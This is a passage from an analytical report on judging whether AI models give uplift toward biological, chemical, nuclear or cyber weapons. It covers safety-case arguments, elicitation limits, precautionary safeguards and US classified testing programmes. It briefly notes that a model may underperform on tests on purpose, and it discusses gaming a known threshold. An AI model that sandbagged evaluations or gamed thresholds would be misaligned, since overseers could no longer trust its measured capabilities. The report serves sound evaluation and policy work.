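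**Uplift = o × s′ − o × s = o × (s′ − s) ≤ o × (1 − s)**

Uplift reaches that maximum if the model makes success at the secret stage certain.

| Actor | Chance at open stage | Chance at secret stage without the model | Overall chance without the model | Highest possible chance with it | Highest possible uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| State programme | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.95 | 0.665 |

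Given the same test result, the novice's uplift is at most 1.8 percentage points, but the state's could be as high as 66.5. The state can nearly always complete the open stage by itself, so a model that is useless at that stage could still supply what the state lacks.

Even the novice's overall chance could rise tenfold, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50, so the bound is reassuring only if few people try.

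The limit on a novice's chance of success doesn't depend much on the assumption that the stages are independent. Nobody can finish the weapon without finishing the open stage, so a novice's overall chance with the model can't exceed 2%, however the two stages are related.

An evaluator could establish a limit like this with far fewer people than it takes to measure a tiny difference between two groups. Suppose 100 novices attempt the open stage with the model's help and all of them fail. By a standard rule, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes is about 3/*n*, which here is 3%. If the stage is necessary, a novice with the model has at most about a 3% chance of building the weapon.

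### Safety cases from inability

Engineers in other industries set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The simplest safety case for AI is an inability argument: the model poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument but doesn't claim it would be sound.

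In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed a detailed inability argument for hacking. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into risk models, each with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. One example is a person with no technical training who looks for flaws in a country's critical infrastructure. For each risk model they choose proxy tasks, such as puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden string of characters. They then set a threshold based on how well people of different skill levels perform, and check whether the model stays below it.

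They also list "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail even if all the evidence is accurate. This list is the most useful part of the template because it shows critics what to check.

Under their definition, a model "cannot uplift" a non-expert if it can't bring that person up to the level of the next tier, a cybersecurity apprentice. This is narrower than counting any rise in the person's chance of success, so a model that tripled a non-expert's chance could count as giving no uplift if the person still did worse than an apprentice.

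Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI model that can't enable a basic attack probably can't enable an advanced one. That is sensible for a novice, who needs help with everything. But the state programme in the example doesn't need help with the easy stage, and AI models' abilities are uneven, so one might be poor at routine laboratory planning but good at a difficult calculation.

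The template treats each claim as true or false, though its designers suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. If an evaluator is 90% sure of each of the four premises of the bottleneck argument, and the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The conclusion might still be true if a premise is false, so 66% is its minimum probability, but few people would call a model safe on that basis.

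An outsider can test a safety case premise by premise if the developer shares enough of the evidence. Using some unpublished material from Anthropic, METR (2026) did this for the company's argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The risk may still have been very low, but a government that relied on the report would have been trusting Anthropic's judgment more than its evidence.

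### Where the premises fail

A stage is necessary only if no other route avoids it, and outsiders know only the public routes. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater, because governments may keep attack methods secret for national security reasons. They suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities. An official could confirm that there is no way around a stage, though for some weapons even that confirmation might be classified.

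Evaluators can publicly say that building a nuclear weapon requires getting plutonium or enriched uranium, but because of secrecy they cannot fully test whether a model helps with that stage. They can test much more in biology, but they disagree about which stages are necessary.

Evaluators can also be wrong about what an actor can do unaided. The Nth Country Experiment showed that bomb design was not a bottleneck for capable physicists. The argument applies only to the actor in the threat model, and real people can stop matching that actor. For example, a novice who hires a trained technician or buys a finished component no longer has only a 2% chance at the open stage.

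Failing a proxy test is evidence that a model is safe only if a dangerous model would pass it. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks their model does badly on, and they recommend outside review of the choice. A test can also be harder than the real job. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of eight companies for the research group Epoch AI, criticizes ProtocolQA, the test on errors in laboratory procedures. Its writers added the errors deliberately, and an attacker could look up the correct procedure. GPT-6 Astra's low score on the open-ended version is therefore weak evidence that the model can't give a beginner the help they need.

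### Weak elicitation

The hardest premise to defend is that the model gives no help, because better elicitation might raise its score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's best performance.

Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. After a project called Naptime gave the model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% of the flaws in one attempt, and all of them when allowed several. An evaluator who certified the model as harmless based on the 5% score would have missed an ability it already had.

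Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse than this suggests. Evaluators worried about misuse only need to find what an attacker could get the model to do, and they may have a version without safeguards and permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. These advantages should be enough to find what an amateur could get from the model, but they disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them.

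Evaluators can't assume they will get more out of a model than a state could. A government may have more money and specialists than they do, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that its true capability is classified. Goemans and colleagues add that a government may have a private collection of software flaws to train a model on. They recommend that evaluators keep improving their prompts, tools and training until the gains become small, and then set the threshold for concern low enough to allow for gains they missed.

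In a recent biology test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to predict and design RNA sequences with up to two hours of computing and one million tokens. The model did better on every measure in a second version, which gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from an older model's attempts. The ordinary test had therefore understated what the model could do with more time and earlier work to build on, both of which a patient attacker could supply. A model may also perform below its ability in a test.

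### How results age

A failure applies to a particular model, with particular tools, on the date of the test. SecureBio says it had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before it delivered its final report, and only a week with the updated versions OpenAI sent partway through. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. If they can download the weights, they can also connect the model to tools that didn't exist when evaluators tested it.

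Even the public version of a model can change within weeks. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of 542 biology prompts. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% because it refused less often. The model's knowledge may not have changed, but anyone using the public version to estimate that knowledge would have got a different answer in November than in October.

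One model's failure is also weak evidence that the next model will fail. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single advance could produce a dangerous ability and the milder one meant to warn of it at the same time, so developers are not guaranteed the time to prepare that they often hope for. The mid-2025 laboratory trial is also a poor guide to newer models.

A model that passes keeps the capability it showed unless somebody changes it, so one that could plan an experiment in May can still do so in December. But the uplift it gives may shrink over those months if free models catch up and become part of the baseline.

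A safety case therefore needs regular revision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes it as a document that engineers maintain from the start of a system's development until they retire the system. A one-page certificate issued at launch would be a poor substitute, particularly for a model whose weights nobody can withdraw.

### The precautionary argument

When a model passes, evaluators lose the bottleneck argument but don't gain proof of uplift. The precautionary argument tells a developer what to do in that position:

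1. The model passes tests that earlier models failed, and those failures were the main evidence that the earlier models were safe.
2. Nobody has other strong evidence that the uplift is small.
3. If the uplift is large, the harm could be very great.
4. Protections cost much less than that harm.

The developer should therefore treat the model as dangerous, although it may not be. Better evidence could later make the protections unnecessary without showing that adopting them was a mistake.

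In simplified form, protections are worth adopting if:

**q × r × L > C**

Here *q* is the chance that the unprotected model leads to a disaster that wouldn't have happened otherwise, *r* is the share of such disasters that the protections would prevent, *L* is the loss from a disaster, and *C* is the cost of the protections. If protections cost $100 million and would prevent half of such disasters, each causing a $1 trillion loss, they are worth adopting when *q* is more than 1 in 5,000. A model's passing a multiple-choice test could not show that *q* is below that level.

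### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

Anthropic followed this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required these protections for any model that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The policy also put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which explained in its announcement that it had to apply the stricter standard unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released a few months earlier, had been far enough below. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tested.

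Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, but could not rule it out. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved more modestly, so Anthropic kept it under the older standard. The tests therefore distinguished between two models from the same company.

The protections matched the threat model fairly closely. Classifiers checked users' questions and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only on biological weapons. More than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, protected the model's weights from criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic didn't design these controls mainly to stop governments.

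Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified even though the published tests weren't strong evidence that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. They also found that, in its trial of attack planning, Anthropic set one threshold for significant additional risk at five times the internet-only average of 25%, which would mean a score of 125%. If scores couldn't exceed 100%, Opus 4's 2.5-fold improvement would look comfortably safe only because no model could have reached the threshold.

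OpenAI used similar reasoning about hacking in 2026. It slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Objections to precaution

One objection is that precaution punishes developers for testing. A company that runs no tests gets no alarming results, so it never has to act on any. Ho and Berg found no published biological risk evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek as of June 2025. Anthropic's rule avoids this problem by requiring protections for any model that hasn't been shown to be far below the threshold, including an untested one. But the rule was voluntary and bound only Anthropic.

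Critics also consider the tests a poor basis for policy. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for more precise threat models and realistic, properly controlled experiments, and warns governments against requiring assessments that lack rigour. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* replies that uplift studies are the strongest evidence, but that benchmarks are still important as weaker evidence. Both points are reasonable. A benchmark result is a good enough reason to add a filter to a commercial chatbot, since the company can remove the filter later, but a poor reason to ban a type of research.

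Precautionary protections can also stay in place much longer than intended. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to have crossed the threshold. Sixteen months later, the company still found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the equivalent threshold. A company can't easily show that a model is below a threshold when the model passes nearly every test on which a failure could have shown this.

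In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) described being in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to argue that the risk was high. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its case was weak because it was uncertain itself. A company can be careful with its own product on thin evidence, but its competitors will want better evidence before they accept the same burdens.

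Those costs have grown. When Anthropic described improvements to its filters, it explained that it had launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked because of concerns about dual-use research. In the formula, *C* includes the cost to every student and medical researcher who couldn't get an answer.

The protections may also work less well than the calculation assumes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers didn't run on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Those figures don't show that anyone misused the models, but a company that assumed its filters covered all its traffic would have overestimated *r*.

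### The correlation argument

The correlation argument is that a model's score on unclassified questions may predict how much it could help with the secret stages, because models that do well on unclassified questions about a subject tend to do well on other questions about it. Unlike the bottleneck argument, this doesn't require the unclassified task to be a necessary stage, only a good predictor.

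Suppose 10% of models could help with a particular secret stage. An open test gives a positive result for 80% of the models that could help (the detection rate) and for 20% of those that couldn't (the false-alarm rate). Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model with a positive result could really help:

**P(can help | positive) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%**

For a negative result:

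**P(can help | negative) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 3%**

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models could provide weapons uplift, and 80 of them test positive. Of the other 900, 180 also test positive. Most of the 260 positives are therefore false alarms, even though the test is fairly good. A negative result is more useful, because it lowers the chance that a model could provide uplift from 10% to about 3%.

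These answers depend heavily on the two rates:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance the model can help after a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 80% | 50% | 15% | 4% |
| 40% | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row the test is worthless because neither result changes the chance. An outsider who sees only the open scores can't tell which row describes the real test. To estimate the detection rate, somebody has to find models that can help with the secret stage and check how many the open test flags. Finding those models requires classified questions, answers or judgments.

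Even an evaluator with full access would struggle to estimate the rates precisely. Measuring an 80% detection rate to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 60 models that have the ability. There are far fewer than 60 independent leading models. An evaluator could test many versions of the same few models, but those versions would share strengths and weaknesses.

There is little public evidence that scores on open and classified tests are correlated. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* presents SecureBio's finding that the leading models' scores have risen on all the biology tests SecureBio tracks. A general ability behind all those scores would explain the rise, but nearly every AI score has risen over the same years, including scores on tests unrelated to biology. A more useful comparison would take models of similar general ability and check whether those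 with better open scores also did better on the classified questions. Li and colleagues found that open and sensitive biology scores were similar, but their sensitive questions weren't classified.

The correlation might also fail for specific reasons. A model may have read every public physics textbook and still lack a fact that appears only in a weapons laboratory's files, or it may work that fact out. A developer may have removed the public material on a subject from the training data, which would lower the open score but leave the model's general reasoning intact. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a score of 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions predicts a similar score on more questions from the same set, but real attacks don't come from that set.

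As models improve, the open test becomes a worse predictor. Once every leading model passes it, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both 100%, so a pass leaves the chance at 10%, the same as before the test.

### What an evaluator can claim

How easily a published claim about uplift can be defended depends heavily on its wording. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gave limited uplift to threat actors who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons. This is much easier to defend than OpenAI's 2024 conclusion, reached without access to classified information, that o1 couldn't meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon. Anthropic's claim is limited to the people for whom a bottleneck argument can work.

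An accurate statement about a threshold can still mislead readers. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 didn't cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. The threshold requires a model to substitute for a world-leading specialist, so a model can save a capable weapons team a good deal of work and still remain below it.

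The claims in the table are invented, but they follow from the three arguments. A claim in the middle column is supportable only if the evaluator has done the work it describes.

| Evidence | Supportable claim | Unsupportable claim |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 novices with the model fail a necessary stage | If there is no way around this stage, a lone novice with this model has at most about a 3% chance of building the weapon. | The model can't help anyone build this weapon. |
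| The same result, applied to a state programme | This test doesn't usefully limit the help a state could get. | The risk from states is low. |
| The model beats specialists on open virology questions | We can no longer use this test to rule out significant help for novices. | Novices can now make biological weapons. |
| The company adds protections after a pass | We don't know whether the model needs these protections, and we are applying them in case it does. | The protections prove that the model is dangerous. |
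| The model does badly on open nuclear questions | The model did badly on these topics with the methods we used. We didn't test weapons design. | The model knows nothing useful to a nuclear weapons programme. |
| Open scores match scores on private, unclassified questions | The public questions are a fair guide to our private ones. | The public questions predict how the model would do on classified ones. |
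| The model fails in March, and the developer publishes its weights in June | In March, with the tools we had then, we couldn't get the model to do this. | Nobody who downloads the model will be able to get it to do this. |

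## What do classified evaluations add, and can outsiders rely on them?

A classified evaluation can cover the secret stages that an unclassified one has to leave out, and its graders can know the right answers. People outside the government can't yet rely much on these evaluations, because the US has published almost no results from its classified tests of AI models. The main classified testing process it has announced covers only hacking.

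### The NNSA's tests of Claude

In April 2024 NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it, for example to develop nuclear weapons. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed that nobody had used a leading AI model in a Top Secret environment before. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use.

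In a setting like this, a weapons scientist can ask questions that nobody could lawfully type into a commercial chatbot and say freely whether the answers are right. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said whether the questions included Restricted Data. Anthropic didn't disclose the findings, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

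Anthropic and the NNSA later developed the nuclear classifier. That is weak evidence that the NNSA found something worth blocking, since a cautious company might have built one even if the evaluation had found nothing.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to lift all its safeguards on the military's use of Claude, because it was worried about mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement. President Trump said the government would blacklist the company, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The Energy Department, the NNSA's parent, then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, as Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

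It isn't publicly known whether the nuclear testing survived, and Anthropic's September system card for Mythos 5.1 has no nuclear section. The government never cut all its ties with the company. CAISI's testing agreement with Anthropic was still running in May, in an updated form, and *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) found that many federal agencies were still using Claude in September. That month, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, according to The Next Web.

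### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns defending computers against hackers who use AI. Section 3 covers testing and gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for companies.

The benchmarking process must "assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the White House's national cyber director and several other officials. The order gives no definition or score. It classifies the process but doesn't explicitly require the threshold to be secret, though officials haven't published one. They may share their assessments with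 developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer can help choose those partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order specifies that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory licence for new models.

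A company may still find it hard to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, contrasts the order with the administration's decision to require Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The briefing also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

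The order doesn't mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The Energy Department isn't among the agencies it names for the benchmarking, although other agencies can join "as appropriate". A model that was poor at hacking but could solve a hard problem in weapons design would not be a covered frontier model. If a company truthfully reports that its model isn't covered, readers learn nothing about how much uplift the model gives for those weapons.

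Starting with hacking made sense because Anthropic had recently found that its Mythos model was very good at detecting flaws in software. But outsiders need classified tests least for hacking, since they can check an attack by running it.

### What Memorandum 11 adds

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It told the director of national intelligence and the Defense Department, acting through the NSA's director, to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by 3 October. The methods can be classified, and officials need to publish them only "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if money is available, and for partnerships with willing companies that may include joint red-teaming.

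Most of this concerns whether the AI systems the government uses are reliable, secure and controllable, which is a separate question from whether a public model could help a terrorist. The partnerships are mainly meant to help companies protect their models, for example from rivals who train copies on a model's answers.

The memorandum does bear on the NNSA's tests. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets them make exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". The Energy Department could use such an exception to keep testing Claude. The memorandum also rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, which had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test models in classified settings. The NNSA can probably continue without that instruction, since its tests began six months before Biden's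 memorandum. Trump's memorandum also said that a classified annex would follow within 90 days, which could contain new instructions that outsiders can't read.

### CAISI's agreements and its missing reports

CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, but it also takes part in classified ones. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that "support testing in classified environments", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test the companies' models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, so the agreements could let a nuclear or intelligence specialist test any of the three companies' models. NIST hasn't disclosed whether any have done so.

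Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in force, with new terms. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but had published reports on far fewer.

A week after the executive order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI was to continue its internal tests and its work with other agencies.

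The halt was incomplete, since the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and NIST's item on GLM-5.3 all came later. All three are Chinese models, so the halt may have applied mainly to American ones, though officials haven't published its terms.

CAISI's work has also reached the public through a partner. In October, Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. The two organizations worked on it under a research agreement announced in February 2025, and the government chose the subject.

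Scale keeps DualChem's 600 questions private. They cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and they are realistic but ambiguous in purpose because earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models. The models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

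DualChem is useful because there is so little public evidence on chemistry. The test includes no novices, although Scale's lead researcher described it as a study of how much uplift a novice can get.

CAISI's independence has also come into question. According to Reuters, summarizing a report by The Information, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage the office around April. By October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes officials who were already reporting informally to a White House office. Closer contact could get test results to decision-makers faster, but it also makes it easier for them to withhold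 an awkward result.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. Stanciuc (2026) confirmed in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests measure hacking. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House didn't release the document, the measures testers would use, or the date companies would start using the framework. It still hadn't released the framework on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

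Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get them. The government quickly produced 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything of interest. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer took part in the discussions. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, argued that secret criteria invite corruption and lead to mistakes that openness could prevent.

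The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross's office sent the refusal in a letter. That office, which has a say in which models are covered and helped to stop CAISI's reports, is now also withholding the rules.

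### The case for secrecy

The best argument for classified tests is that they can draw on better knowledge of the threat. An intelligence agency may know at which stage a foreign weapons programme failed and can write tasks about that stage. Classified hacking tests can use unpublished vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra once passed an open test by recalling a published vulnerability, which it couldn't have done with one known only to the NSA.

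Publication could also help adversaries. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the order's secrecy but acknowledges that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Publishing the hardest weapons questions or the names of the highest-scoring models would also help attackers.

A secret threshold is also harder to game. A developer that knows its model will be covered at a score of 70 can train the model to score 68 without making it much less dangerous.

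These reasons for secrecy apply to the test questions, some answers and perhaps the threshold. They are much weaker reasons for hiding who runs the tests, which dangers the tests cover, how many models the government has tested, or what happens after a model crosses the threshold, because an adversary could do very little with that information.

### The case against, and a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists

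The NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch errors. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. GAO's absence matters because it found that officials couldn't explain their export threshold for military computers in the 1990s.

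The NSA also has interests of its own, as the Dual_EC_DRBG affair suggested. A low threshold would bring more models to the government before release, and the NSA could use them to find flaws to fix or exploit. The order calls for limits on how officials use the models, but these are presumably in the unpublished framework.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, which are non-profit organizations that work mainly for the government. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and contracts with the department. Government officials would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria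 for becoming a trusted partner, since the order sets none.

The proposal would have a second set of experts check the testing before a verdict is reached, at fairly low cost. The centres don't depend on AI companies for money, so they have no stake in whether a particular model is covered. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so an assessor that found the NSA's test poor would have to say so to its main customer. Congress could reduce this problem by choosing and paying the assessors itself.

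### A cleared panel with a public summary

Assessors help outsiders only if they can publish something. Readers of the Skipjack panel's report couldn't see how much of the NSA's work the panel had checked for itself. An AI panel could do better by sampling the test's questions at random. If a share *f* of the questions is faulty and the panel examines *k* of them, the chance that it finds no fault is about:

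**P(no fault found) = (1 − f)ᵏ**

If 5% of the questions in a large benchmark are faulty, a panel that checks 59 of them at random has less than a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong. It could therefore tell the public, without revealing any question, that specialists had checked 59 randomly chosen questions and agreed with every answer, and that probably fewer than 5% of the benchmark's answers were wrong.

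The panel would also have to look for what the test leaves out, which sampling can't reveal. A benchmark with 600 correct questions about the wrong stage would pass a sampling check. Members would need to know enough about real weapons programmes to notice the omission, and many people with that knowledge have worked for the agencies under review.

Readers would have good reason to trust a summary that included the reviewers' names, who chose them, what they asked to see but were refused, and any dissent. They would have much less reason to trust a bare statement that experts had reviewed the process and found it sound.

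### Comparing open and classified scores

An agency could also give the same models an open test and a classified one, then publish how well the results agree. Outsiders could use this to judge how far to trust the open test, which they can run themselves. The agency could leave out the models' names to avoid advertising the most dangerous one.

Suppose it tests 20 models and gets these invented results, where passing means showing the worrying ability:

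| | Passes classified test | Fails classified test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes open test | 6 | 5 |
| Fails open test | 0 | 9 |

The open test raised five false alarms but missed none of the six models that could help with the secret stage. That looks excellent, but six is a small number. If the open test misses a share *m* of such models, it catches all six with probability (1 − *m*)⁶. The largest value of *m* that keeps this probability at 5% or more is:

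**m = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%**

The open test might still miss more than a third of the dangerous models. The comparison would be more informative if the open test did badly, because even two or three missed models would stop developers from using a low open score as reassurance.

No government appears to have published such a comparison. For hacking, the executive order already allows officials to share assessments with researchers. A nuclear comparison would be more valuable but much harder to release, because the table would reveal that at least six models could help with a secret stage of weapons design. The agency would also have to repeat the comparison regularly, because new models may pass the open test for different reasons.

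### Hiding the test and the model from each other

An agency may not want a developer to see its questions, and a developer may not want the agency to have its model's weights. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on private data. They are researching ways to run evaluations when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) lists national security, intellectual property and data protection as possible reasons for the confidentiality. It describes planned research and includes no commitment to run a classified benchmark this way.

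Engineers have two main approaches to the problem. One uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory and can prove which program it is running. The agency sends in encrypted questions, the developer sends in an encrypted model, and only the agreed result comes out. Both sides have to trust the chip's maker and hope nobody finds a flaw in the chip.

The other approach splits every secret number into random-looking pieces. Suppose the agency's secret is 7 and the developer's is 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The agency splits 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107, or 07. The developer splits 5 into 91 and 14. One computer gets 62 and 91 and adds them to get 53. A second computer gets 45 and 14 and adds them to get 59. Adding 53 and 59 gives 112, or 12, which is the sum of 7 and 5. The pieces on one computer don't reveal either secret, provided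 that the two computers don't share their pieces.

A language model runs mostly on additions and multiplications, so computers can in principle run a whole evaluation on split numbers, although multiplication takes extra steps. Evaluating a model this way takes far more computing and communication than running it normally, so enclaves are more practical for large models.

Whichever method they use, the agency and the developer have to grade the answers inside the protected system too, because a model's answer might be as sensitive as the question. They also have to limit the number of tests, because a developer that could submit hundreds of slightly different models, each trained without one subject, could work out from the changes in score what the secret questions covered. The agency might also face a legal obstacle, since officials may not accept encryption as enough protection for classified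 questions on a company's hardware.

A hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, would be a simpler way to help with the complaint that the NSA both sets and applies the standard. Before testing, the agency could publish a fingerprint of its questions and threshold. If it later changed the threshold, a cleared auditor would notice that the fingerprint no longer matched. The agency would have to add a long random number to the file before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, if the threshold were a whole number from 0 to 100 and had its own fingerprint, anyone could find it by fingerprinting all 101 possibilities.

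### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Arms control experts have faced a similar problem. If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors need to know that the objects they are shown are real warheads, but the owner can't let them learn the design. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers use to convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

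The inspectors compare warheads with one they trust, called the template. They send a beam of neutrons through each object onto a bank of detectors, which record neutrons as bubbles. An ordinary measurement would produce an image of the inside. To prevent that, the owner secretly adds bubbles to each detector beforehand, choosing the number so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

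Suppose the agreed total is 1,000. If *t* is the number of bubbles that the template would add to a detector, and *u* is the number that the tested object adds, then:

**Final count = (1,000 − t) + u**

If the object matches the template, *u* equals *t* on average and the final count is about 1,000 at every detector, so the inspectors see a blank image. If the template would add 360 bubbles at one detector and a fake adds 500, the final count there is about 1,140. A count of 1,000 typically varies randomly by about √1,000, or 32, so a difference of 140 is very unlikely to be chance.

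If the owner always put in exactly 640 bubbles, only the 360 from the beam would vary, typically by about 19, and an inspector who repeated the measurement could work out the 360 from that variation. The owner therefore has to vary the starting number at random too, so that the total varies by about 32 whatever the design.

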